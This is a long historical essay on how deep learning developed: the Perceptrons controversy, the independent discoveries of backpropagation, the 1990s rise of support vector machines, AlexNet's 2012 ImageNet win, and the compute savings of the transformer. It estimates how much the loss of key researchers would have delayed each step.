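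A network with a middle layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, which a network without one cannot do. One middle unit fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about whether such networks could learn. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that somebody might yet find a powerful theorem. Many readers still took their book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

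### Most of the field had left before the book appeared

Minsky once told a journalist that several thousand papers on perceptrons had come out before 1969, and that *Perceptrons*, the book he published that year with Seymour Papert, put a stop to them. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field was in crisis by 1965 or 1966, and he calls the book the "last push".

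Three American groups could have answered it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had run into trouble with its neural network machines and moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning method worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had stopped its neural network work when funding ran out in 1966, and was now building robots with the rule-based methods that Minsky favored. Only Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, including one called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak.

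Rosenblatt was short of money. Marvin Denicoff managed grants at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor. He told Olazaran that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA (now DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out, because he wasn't promising practical results. In 1970 the Mansfield Amendment required military research money to serve a direct military need, and a colleague at Cornell recalled that Rosenblatt's remaining grants "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

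He had few other places to apply for funding. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), American AI research grew largely on public money, and most of the federal support came from DARPA and other parts of the military. When one agency funds most of a field, its doubts about a method can end research on it.

These dates clear the book, but not Minsky and Papert, whose main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. They later admitted that they had wanted to stop people from spending money and effort on perceptrons. Papert objected to the way others used their work, and wrote that more than half of the book described surprising things perceptrons could do. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, he complains that the standard history gives him a part in a fairy tale. Both men had something to gain from their accounts, since Minsky spoke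 when neural networks were out of favor and Papert when they were back in favor.

Olazaran's own explanation is that rule-based AI was becoming an established field, with its own laboratories, sponsors and control over scarce computers, and had the power to make a narrow theorem look like a general verdict. He returned to the argument in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), where he holds that technical superiority is the result of a scientific dispute and so can't explain how the dispute ended. That view makes it easy to underrate a simple technical reason for the decline, which is that everybody who tried to train several layers had failed. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a bigger machine would have been pointless in the 1960s.

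The evidence supports both explanations for the lull, sponsors and training. A better-connected Rosenblatt might have shortened it if sponsors were the problem, but he would have needed backpropagation first if the problem was training.

### Many people found backpropagation

Several people separately worked out the method's central calculation, most of them for purposes that had nothing to do with neural networks.

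| Date | Who | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Lev Pontryagin, Arthur Bryson, Yu-Chi Ho and others | Finding the best way to control a machine or process |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa, Helsinki | Tracking rounding errors through a long calculation |
| Early 1970s | Paul Werbos, Harvard | Neural networks, then political forecasting |
| 1985 | David Parker in the United States, LeCun in France | Neural networks |
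| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Neural networks |

Without any one of these people, the method would still have been found. But the list makes the field look closer to using it than it was. Olazaran points out that a similar formula in control engineering made no difference until somebody used it to train a network. Before the 1980s, only Werbos tried to do that, without success.

Werbos took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. The standard artificial neuron at the time switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at its threshold. The slope of that step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the chain rule can't be used to work out which way to move the weights. Werbos proposed a neuron with a smooth response, arguing that real neurons fire at many different rates. By Werbos's account, Minsky told him it wasn't promising. Minsky, who also remembered the visit, told Olazaran that the idea was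 trivial and that he had not thought it practical, since it took around 100,000 repetitions and methods of this kind usually got stuck on poor solutions.

Werbos said that his Harvard committee thought the work was enough for a seminar paper but not for a doctorate, so he applied the method to models of nationalism. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to Charles Smith, an MIT mathematician, who liked the idea but told Werbos that, as a civil servant, he was the wrong person for it. Smith then moved to a foundation that helped pay for the group in which Rumelhart and Hinton developed their version. Werbos suspected that they had heard of his idea by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied it and said he had never heard of Werbos at the time.

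Papert thought the experiments Rumelhart and Hinton published in 1986 were so small that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. If he was right, the field went without a usable method for about 15 years because nobody with influence wanted it. An idea with several inventors can survive the death or departure of any one of them and still be neglected. Gwern, who thinks ideas were never scarce, would add that bigger networks had to wait for cheaper computers anyway.

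By 1986, Parker and LeCun already had backpropagation, and Rumelhart thought that Parker had been working on it since about 1982. Without the *Nature* paper, backpropagation would probably have become well known by 1990 at the latest.

### Why statistical methods won in the 1990s

Neural networks were popular when the second decline began. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) cites a count by Guice showing that publications about them increased tenfold between 1980 and 1990. LeCun's handwriting reader was first trained on examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to sort mail by ZIP code, and in 1996 NCR put the technology into its check-reading machines.

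The main competitor, the support vector machine, also came out of Bell Labs, where Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published its modern form in 1995. It separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. When no straight boundary works well, a mathematical shortcut called a kernel lets the method work as though each example had many extra features.

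Support vector machines had practical advantages over neural networks. Finding the widest gap between two classes is a problem with a single best answer, so two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same result. A neural network's result depended on its random starting weights, number of layers and training step size, and after a bad result a student couldn't tell whether the idea or the settings were at fault. Support vector machines also came with a theory of why they should work on new examples, and they did well with the few thousand examples that most researchers had.

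The weakness of kernel methods was hard to see at the time because almost every dataset was small. These methods compare examples in pairs, which suited a dataset of 10,000 examples, with about 50 million pairs, but not one of a million, with about 500 billion.

Support vector machines became as accurate as neural networks even at reading handwritten digits, the networks' strongest task. On a standard test, the best of LeCun's 1998 networks misread 0.7% of digits, and by 2002 a support vector machine misread 0.56%. Speech recognition already relied on hidden Markov models. According to Communications of the ACM, Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which link beliefs to evidence by explicit probabilities, attracted researchers from both the logical and the neural camps. The standard AI textbook of 1995 had 27 chapters, one of them on neural networks.

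A careful researcher with 5,000 examples and one workstation in 1998 would usually have been right to pick a support vector machine, so prejudice isn't needed to explain the decline of neural networks. Prejudice may have come later. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, all at Microsoft, wrote that submissions to the field's main conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, in 2000 were less likely to be accepted if their titles included "neural networks".

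### How few people were left

Publication counts suggest that neural networks were still an active field in the mid-1990s, when researchers were supposedly abandoning them. For *La revanche des neurones* ("The Revenge of the Neurons"), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched a large database of scientific papers for terms from each tradition and found 106,278 papers on neural networks and 65,522 on rule-based AI. Rule-based AI had led in publications since the early 1960s, but neural networks were clearly ahead by the mid-1990s.

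The totals run to early 2018, so they include several years of the deep learning boom. The comparison over time stops in 2005 and is less affected by this, but it measures a ratio, which could have risen simply because interest in rule-based expert systems had collapsed. The search terms also match anyone who mentions an "artificial neural network", including engineers and chemists who used a small network as a ready-made tool. Cardon and colleagues therefore give good evidence that thousands of people knew what a neural network was, but they can't show how many were trying to train deep ones, which was a much smaller number.

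Four groups did most of that work, and some of their leaders had more secure careers than others. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defense. Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on the check reader at Bell Labs, went to Montreal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, worked on networks that read sequences, and he and Sepp Hochreiter published the LSTM in 1997. LeCun mostly left neural networks for several years after AT&T split up in 1996, and worked on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned pages. He returned to neural networks in the early 2000s and moved to New York University.

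In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a private organization that funds collaboration between researchers in different places, started a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton directed it, and LeCun and Bengio were members. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, less than 1% of what DARPA had spent annually on Strategic Computing. The money paid for meetings, students and time, and the program let members discuss their work with people who already thought neural networks were worth studying.

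An invented example shows why a program like this can matter more than any one of its members. Suppose each of the four groups has a 60% chance of giving up within ten years, independently of the others. The probability that all four give up is then 0.6⁴, or 13%. If the chance without the program is 90% for Toronto, Montreal and New York, that probability rises to 0.9³ × 0.6, or 44%. Removing Hinton but leaving the other three groups at 60% raises it only to 0.6³, or 22%.

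People outside this circle also worked on neural networks. Japan had a strong tradition of its own, and Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 used a form of convolution, as LeCun's networks later did. In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen had a large following for networks that sort data into maps without being given the right answers. At Microsoft, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt brought the error on handwritten digits down to 0.4% in 2003 with a network of LeCun's type, winning back the record from support vector machines. Simard had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so he didn't arrive at the approach independently, but he didn't need the Canadian program to keep going.

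### The idea and the skill

In 2010, anyone could still find the 1986 paper in a library and read about training a deep network by backpropagation. The knowledge of how to make such a network learn was harder to preserve, because much of it consisted of small choices that researchers had discovered by trial and error.

The smooth neuron that had made backpropagation possible caused one of the main difficulties. If the neuron's output is o, its slope is

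f′ = o(1 − o)

which is never more than 1/4. The backward sweep multiplies by one such slope for every layer it crosses. After eight layers the signal has shrunk to at most 1/65,536 of its size, unless large weights make up for it, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Hochreiter described this problem in 1991 in a student thesis that Schmidhuber supervised.

The best-known solution is the rectifier, a neuron that outputs zero for a negative total and passes on a positive total unchanged. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so it doesn't itself shrink the signal. Fukushima used it in 1969, but nobody knew how much it helped deep networks to train until groups in New York, Toronto and Montreal showed this between 2009 and 2011.

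Skill of this kind spread mainly through people. According to Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft in 2009 and within months matched a speech system the company had been developing for over a decade. Another of his students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. Both companies could already read the papers, but they made progress only after someone who had trained such networks arrived.

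But fast hardware reduced the need for skill. Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano set their digit-recognition record with an older type of neuron because a graphics card let them train long enough for its weak signals to take effect. A newcomer with a good card could have recovered much of the lost skill by trial and error, probably in two or three years.

### What their absence would have cost

In the delay formula, T is 2012, when AlexNet convinced the field, and t′ is the year somebody else could have trained a comparable network and got people to notice. The dates in the table are rough judgments based on what other groups were doing at the time.

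| Who is missing | Nearest substitute | Substitute ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986 | Parker and LeCun | By 1990 | None |
| LeCun in the 1980s | Groups building on Fukushima's design | By 2000 | None |
| Hinton from 2004 | Montreal, New York, Lugano | 2011 to 2013 | 0 to 1 year |
| The whole Canadian program | Lugano, Microsoft | 2012 to 2015 | 0 to 3 years |
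| The Canadian program and Lugano | Newcomers with graphics cards | 2015 to 2020 | 3 to 8 years |

Losing the early pioneers would not in itself have delayed deep learning, because others had decades to make the same discoveries before the chips and data were ready. But it could have had indirect effects. Without the excitement of 1986, fewer students would have entered the field, and some of the people who could have made those discoveries later might have been studying something else.

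The estimated delay without the whole Canadian program depends mostly on Schmidhuber's team in Lugano. Its networks won image contests in 2011, so if only technical skill mattered, the delay would be zero. But those wins had changed few minds, and the team had not entered ImageNet. Up to three years seems a fair allowance for Lugano or Microsoft to produce something the whole field would notice. The delay could be longer if interest from Canada had helped Lugano find money and students, which is plausible but hard to measure.

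The last row is the most uncertain. The field neglected multilayer networks for about 17 years after 1969, so a second long lull is conceivable. But in 1969 few people had trained a neural network, and computers were too slow for useful ones. By 2010 AI textbooks covered neural networks, thousands of people used small ones, and a graphics card that could train a large one cost about $500, so one curious student could have restarted the work. Nobody can say when that student would have appeared, which is why the range is three to eight years.

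## Was the 2012 ImageNet result overdue or premature?

The delays estimated for Hinton, LeCun and the others are all measured from 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, but that date might itself have been late or early. The result was overdue if someone could have achieved it years before, and premature if nobody else was about to achieve it. Both can be true, because researchers can have the tools for something without planning to use them.

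### How ImageNet was made

Fei-Fei Li had already built one image dataset when she arrived at Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student at Caltech, she had spent a few months checking Google image search results by hand to make Caltech 101, which had 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. According to Understanding AI, she found that computer vision programs did better with larger and more varied collections. She now wanted a dataset that covered every kind of object people commonly see, a number the vision scientist Irving Biederman had put at about 30,000. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words grouped by meaning. Removing the verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth" left about 22,000.

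Image searches for each noun supplied candidate pictures, but a person had to confirm that each picture matched the noun. Li planned to pay Princeton undergraduates to do this. Even after she and her graduate student Jia Deng had streamlined the work as much as they could, they calculated that it would take more than 18 years.

Amazon had opened Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small paid tasks, a couple of years earlier. Labeling ImageNet with its workers took two years and nearly exhausted the lab's money. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection, for a total of at least 42 million judgments. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, reports about 49,000 workers from 167 countries, so each made more than 850 judgments on average.

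Li presented ImageNet at a 2009 conference, but only as a poster. To attract more interest, she started an annual contest in 2010, using 1,000 of the categories and about 1.4 million pictures. The organizers kept the test answers secret and scored the entries themselves. The main measure was top-5 error, the percentage of pictures for which the correct label was not among an entry's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the results.

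| Year | Teams classifying pictures | Winner | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | 6 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | 18 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Support vector machines won the first two contests. The second drew fewer teams and brought little progress, and afterward Li thought it was "time to start wondering if we'd lost."

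### What AlexNet was

Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students, expected neural networks to keep improving as they got more data, and he saw ImageNet as the chance to show it. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to try. Krizhevsky had already written fast graphics-card code for convolutional networks and tested it on a set of tiny images. Hinton said on Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that he hadn't really wanted to work on ImageNet himself. He bought Krizhevsky two graphics cards, which went into a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

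*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. Five convolutional layers detected patterns in each picture, and three more layers used those patterns to choose among the 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky split the network between his two GTX 580 graphics cards. One training run went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times and took five to six days.

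Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the settings and retraining. At that training speed, one computer can finish at most about 66 runs in a year, so he had far fewer attempts than Gwern's account of cheap trials might suggest.

Rectifiers helped the network learn, as did training on patches cut from different parts of each picture, which gave it many versions of the same photograph. Dropout also helped by switching off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step, so that no neuron could depend too heavily on particular others. Hinton recalled that dropout improved the result by about one percentage point.

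The 16.4% error rate came from averaging the predictions of several networks. With extra training images from the full ImageNet collection, the team reached 15.3%. The test categories changed slightly from year to year, so comparisons with earlier winners are inexact, but those changes are far too small to explain a gap of almost ten points.

### Signs that it was overdue

AlexNet's design was old. It had eight layers, only one more than LeCun's 1998 document reader. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a forum post, Andrej Karpathy writes that the LeCun of 1989 would have found the design and training method extremely recognizable. He gives most of the credit to the engineers behind faster chips, bigger hard drives, image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. He can't think of any one thing that could have produced AlexNet ten years earlier. We would expect this from the delay formula,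 since neither Mechanical Turk nor CUDA existed in 2002.

The claim that the result was two years overdue is easier to defend. Nvidia released the GTX 580 in November 2010, so nobody could have trained exactly this network much before 2011. But Krizhevsky and colleagues tried a version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, which fit on one card, and its error was only 1.2 points higher. On the images from the 2010 contest, the full network had an error of 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner. A smaller network on a slower card would therefore have had a margin of about ten points. Someone who began when ImageNet came out in 2009 could probably have won the first contest, in 2010.

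Researchers had combined convolutional networks with graphics cards in print by February 2011, when *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a fast version that learned its own features. Their network, later nicknamed DanNet, then won four contests. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, lists them as Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, image segmentation in spring 2012, and object detection in large medical images in September 2012, though Hsu puts all four in 2011. On traffic signs, DanNet had an error of 0.56%, against an average of 1.16% for human test subjects and 1.69% for the next best machine, from LeCun's group.

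Schmidhuber led the laboratory and has long complained that others get too much of the credit. But the wins themselves are solid evidence, because outsiders organized the contests and, according to his *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), only they knew the test sets. He also argues that AlexNet's rectifiers and dropout helped but weren't necessary for winning, which fits Hinton's own figure of one point for dropout.

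Speech recognition had changed even earlier. Hinton told Mitchell that after his group's 2009 results, the speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google had all switched to neural networks by 2010. He attributed this to the millions of labeled examples that speech researchers had, thanks to DARPA, and vision researchers lacked. So neural networks won about three years before AlexNet in a field that had enough data.

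Hinton also said that LeCun realized early that a neural network could win the ImageNet contest and tried to get his graduate students and postdocs to enter, but they all declined. Hinton gave no reason, though the way conferences treated papers on neural networks may have discouraged them. If his memory is accurate, a second group knew a neural network could win and lacked only someone willing to spend a year on it.

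### What 1989 could have done with later ideas

The result might have been overdue by much more than two years if researchers had missed simple ideas for decades. In 2022 Karpathy tested something close to this by rebuilding one of LeCun's earliest networks, from 1989, which read handwritten ZIP code digits. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original took three days to train on a workstation, and Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop without using its graphics processor.

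The original dataset seems to be lost, so Andrej Karpathy made a substitute by shrinking digits from a later collection. His copy of the network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper. He then added modern techniques one after another, without making the network bigger.

| Change | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| Faithful copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern measure of error | 87 |
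| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Training pictures shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and rectifiers | 32 |

The new ideas reduced the error by about 60% but made training take nearly four times as long, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989. Training the old network on seven times as many pictures instead cut its mistakes from 82 to 54. Combining the new ideas with the extra pictures brought the mistakes down to 24.

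Karpathy's experiments bear on Gwern's claim that researchers could find good techniques only once experiments were cheap. The largest gain came from shifting each picture by a pixel, which someone with a 1989 workstation could easily have tried. But Karpathy knew which ideas would work, and a laboratory at that time would have spent several days on each failed guess. He also ran out of improvements at this size and concluded that he would need a bigger computer to go much further.

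A 1989 workstation was far too slow to train AlexNet. The 1989 network did about 64,000 multiplications per picture and processed pictures about 168,000 times during training. AlexNet did roughly 700 million multiplications per picture and processed pictures about 108 million times. Its training therefore took about seven million times as many multiplications, which would have kept the 1989 workstation running for nearly 60,000 years. Better ideas could have made neural networks much more accurate at reading digits, and perhaps kept more people in the field, but they couldn't have brought the ImageNet result forward by decades.

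### Signs that it was premature

Before ImageNet, vision researchers had no dataset suitable for training a network like this. Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes LeCun recalling that their datasets had only a few thousand training examples. Researchers using Caltech 101 commonly trained on 15 to 30 pictures per category. The 2008 TinyImages collection had 80 million pictures, but they were only 32 pixels wide, and many of the labels were wrong because nobody had checked them.

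Without Li, vision researchers might have waited until about 2014 for a large set of carefully checked pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues name COCO, released that year, as the likely next important collection. It had about 328,000 pictures in 91 categories, with each object outlined. Someone else could have turned to Mechanical Turk sooner. Li started ImageNet within about two years of Mechanical Turk's launch, so ImageNet came early.

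Most vision researchers also didn't expect a neural network to win. Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at Berkeley, was one of the skeptics. He has said that neural networks had done little on the tests his field cared about, and that he and his colleagues regarded collections of handwritten digits or tiny pictures as toys. They believed features designed by experts would do better on real photographs. Malik remembers telling Hinton that he would have to succeed on the datasets vision researchers used, and likes to think this helped inspire AlexNet.

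His account explains why DanNet's wins changed so few minds. DanNet recognized traffic signs better than people did, but traffic signs are standardized designs, so the result gave skeptics little evidence about how well such a network would recognize dogs and furniture in photographs.

Even AlexNet didn't settle the matter at once. When Krizhevsky presented it in Florence in October 2012, the audience was impressed but debated how much it proved. Some wondered whether other groups could reproduce it, and whether a network that could name the main object in a picture could also find every object in a crowded scene. Others worried that the training method might stop at a poor solution. Malik says he and others went back to their laboratories to find out. Within a year or two, colleagues led by Ross Girshick had adapted AlexNet to set a record at finding objects in PASCAL VOC, the contest Malik's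 field trusted.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures how far AlexNet was ahead of the older methods. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the earlier pace, the second drop would have taken almost four years instead of one, which puts AlexNet about three years ahead. The lead is four years if progress means cutting the error by a constant percentage each year. It is six years if progress means a steady rise in one divided by the error.

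These figures are based on a trend with only two data points, and the organizers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two. The older methods may also have stopped improving, since no other team in 2012 beat the 2011 winner. In any case, we can't infer from a lead over support vector machines how soon someone else would have entered a neural network.

### The surprise as a natural experiment

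Because the 2012 result surprised the field, Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used it to study how deep learning affected research. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences. Ten were AI conferences, which deep learning transformed, and the other 47 covered subjects it had barely affected. They used those 47 to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at the AI conferences without the 2012 result.

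Ahmed and Wahed estimate that the largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have. Universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute much of this to a "compute divide" between institutions that could afford large amounts of computing and those that couldn't.

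The method works only if companies and universities hadn't adjusted their plans before the 2012 result. Ahmed and Wahed support this assumption by showing that companies' share of papers was similar at AI and other conferences before 2012 and rose only at the AI conferences afterwards. This is good evidence that most of the field didn't anticipate the rise of deep learning.

Counts of conference papers are weaker evidence that nobody expected the result, because a few people who did would hardly show up in them. Yet those few would have determined when the next attempt came. The speech groups at three of the largest companies had switched to neural networks by 2010. Ahmed and Wahed also quote Raina and colleagues' 2009 remark that deep networks were "too slow for large-scale applications", but the point of that paper was that graphics cards could solve the problem.

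### Who would have been next?

In the 2013 contest, nine of the 18 teams had lower error rates than AlexNet's 16.4%. Clarifai, a company started by Matthew Zeiler, who had been a doctoral student at New York University, won with 11.7%. Two teams from the university had 13.5% and 14.2%, and Oxford's had 15.2%. Hinton told Mitchell that after about a year Andrew Zisserman, who led the Oxford group and had been one of his strongest opponents, was making better networks than Toronto's.

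Many of these teams copied parts of AlexNet, but their speed shows that a good group needed about a year, as Krizhevsky did. The date of an independent result therefore depends mainly on when somebody would have started.

| Group | What it had in 2012 | What it lacked | Likely result without AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's group in New York | Convolutional networks, and a leader who expected to win | A willing student | 2013 to 2014 |
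| Schmidhuber's group in Lugano | Fast code for graphics cards and four contest wins | An attempt at ImageNet | 2013 to 2014 |
| Google | A large neural network already tested on ImageNet | Cheap, quick experiments | 2013 to 2014 |
| Oxford and other vision groups | Expertise with photographs | Any belief in neural networks | 2015 or later |

Google may have been the closest. In June 2012, four months before the meeting in Florence, its researchers reported that their cat-recognizing network could also sort pictures into about 20,000 ImageNet categories. Its accuracy was 15.8%, a relative improvement of 70% over the previous record on this much harder task. The result drew attention to neural networks, but few vision researchers had a cluster like Google's to check it themselves.

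If each of the first three groups had a 20% chance of producing a convincing result in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed is 49% in the first year and 87% within three years. With a 40% chance for each, it is 78% in the first year and 95% within two. These percentages are invented, and the groups weren't independent, because they read the same papers and faced the same skeptics. But LeCun's failure to recruit anyone suggests a figure closer to 20%. A delay of one or two years seems most likely, and three is possible.

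### What a delay of one to three years would have changed

A year's delay might have put the contest at risk. It had shrunk from 11 teams to 4, and Li was already reluctant to hold it a third time in 2012. If errors had stayed around 26% for another year, she could reasonably have stopped. The next group would then have had to convince skeptics without a large, field-wide test, which could easily have lengthened the delay.

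The companies involved would probably have been different too. Late in 2012, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company and auctioned it, with bids from Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google, and Sutskever joined Google with him before co-founding OpenAI. If a lab in New York or Lugano had produced the breakthrough, other people would have received those offers.

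Without the 2012 ImageNet result, work on speech and Google's plans for the TPU would have gone ahead on schedule, but companies would have lacked evidence that the method was general. Hinton recalled that they had already seen neural networks work for speech, and that success in vision convinced them the method wasn't limited to one subject. Until neural networks succeeded in a second field, companies would have had less reason to spend heavily on them for anything other than speech.

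A late start would also have delayed the improvements that researchers made once they had a large network to work on. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Krizhevsky's run of five to six days would have taken about three hours on hardware of the same speed. Chips also improved, and would have kept improving even with a late start, as long as gamers bought them. But the 44-fold reduction came from people designing and training better networks, and many of them took up neural networks only after seeing what AlexNet could do.

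## Could language models have been scaled without the transformer?

The 44-fold saving in image recognition came from many improvements, but in language people give most of the credit to one design, the transformer. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017, and nearly every large language model since then has used it. The main alternative at the time was the LSTM. If an LSTM could have done the same work with a few times the compute, the transformer mainly made large language models arrive sooner. If an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much, large language models depended on the transformer or something close to it.

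### What attention replaced

An LSTM summarizes what it has read in a list of numbers, called its state, which it updates with each new token (a word or word fragment). Each update depends on the one before it, so a graphics chip can process many texts in parallel but must go through each text one token at a time. The state also has a fixed size, so later tokens tend to overwrite details from early in a long passage.

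A transformer compares the tokens with one another directly. It computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token j, which gives a score for every pair. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix the values:

weightᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

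new value for token i = Σⱼ weightᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. Google Research's *Transformer* illustrates attention with two sentences in which "it" refers either to an animal or to a street. A French translator has to know which one, because the two nouns have different genders. If the scaled scores for "it" are 2 for "animal", 1 for "street" and 0 for one other word, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new value for "it" comes mostly from "animal". The transformer translated both sentences correctly, and the model behind Google Translate at the time did not.

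All the attention scores for a text come from one matrix multiplication, the operation graphics chips do best. An LSTM needs at least 1,000 sequential steps to read 1,000 tokens, while a 12-layer transformer needs a small, fixed number of steps per layer, however long the text is. The disadvantage is the number of token pairs to score, which roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. In a language model, each token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so 1,000 tokens make about 500,000 pairs. Attention also takes no account of word order, so the designers had to add information about each token's position.

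In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) argue that this overhead makes the transformer a poor choice for small networks but a very good one for large ones.

### Most of the parts already existed

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process text one step at a time. The neural translation systems of 2014 compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, working with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, let the network look back at every word of the original as it produced each word of the translation. According to *Pandemonium*, a history of the transformer on the AI website Hugging Face, several other groups were exploring similar mechanisms, and Bahdanau later told Andrej Karpathy that he thought the idea was inevitable. Inventors have little reason to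 play down their importance, so this is fairly good evidence that attention didn't depend on him.

A related idea dates from 1992. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weight controller" used one network to produce keys and values that changed the weights of another. Researchers later proved the controller equivalent to a simplified transformer, according to an encyclopedia article on the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*.

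By 2016 some researchers were processing language without recurrence. Jakob Uszkoreit and three colleagues at Google published a small network that used only attention and simple layers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, researchers at Facebook published a translation network built from convolutions, like LeCun's image networks. It processed all the words of the original at once and used attention to connect them to the translation.

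The Google team had to combine known parts and show that the result beat the best existing translation systems. The team came together partly by luck. The feature article *Transformers* describes a "serendipitous assembly" of people from different parts of the company, including an intern, Aidan Gomez, and a recent master's graduate, Niki Parmar. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention. Noam Shazeer, an experienced Google engineer, joined after overhearing colleagues discuss the project in a corridor. He told The Batch's *AI Transformed* that several things about LSTMs had frustrated him.

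Many other researchers shared the transformer team's frustration with recurrent networks. At a 2024 Nvidia panel, the team said they had set out to overcome the limits of those networks, and the Facebook group was working on the same problem. Language specialists were less likely to have found the answer. In Quanta Magazine (2025), Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembers Uszkoreit, a member of the team, stressing how little the design owed to any insight about language. The most likely substitutes were therefore engineers at companies with plenty of chips. Researchers took three years to get from attention as an add-on to attention alone, and more of them were trying by 2017, so a delay of one to three years seems reasonable if this team had never met.

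### How much compute it saved

Researchers compare designs by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an LSTM needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a given accuracy and a transformer needs 10¹⁹, the transformer's gain is 10.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the translation results in the 2017 paper that the transformer reduced training compute by a factor of 20 to 50. One of the best earlier systems took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a factor of 23. The larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹, against 1.2 × 10²¹ for a similarly accurate rival, a factor of 52. But both rivals were ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks and use a lot of extra compute to gain a little accuracy. *Attention Is All You Need* reports using less than a quarter of the training compute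 of the best earlier single network for English to French, a gain of a little over four. The gain for translation in 2017 was probably closer to four.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, looked at language models instead of translators. They collected 231 results for models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests, one of Wikipedia articles and the other mostly of newspaper text. The tests measure the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of training text:

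loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The formula also includes a term for steady yearly progress in algorithms, and another that multiplies the loss by a constant if the model is a transformer.

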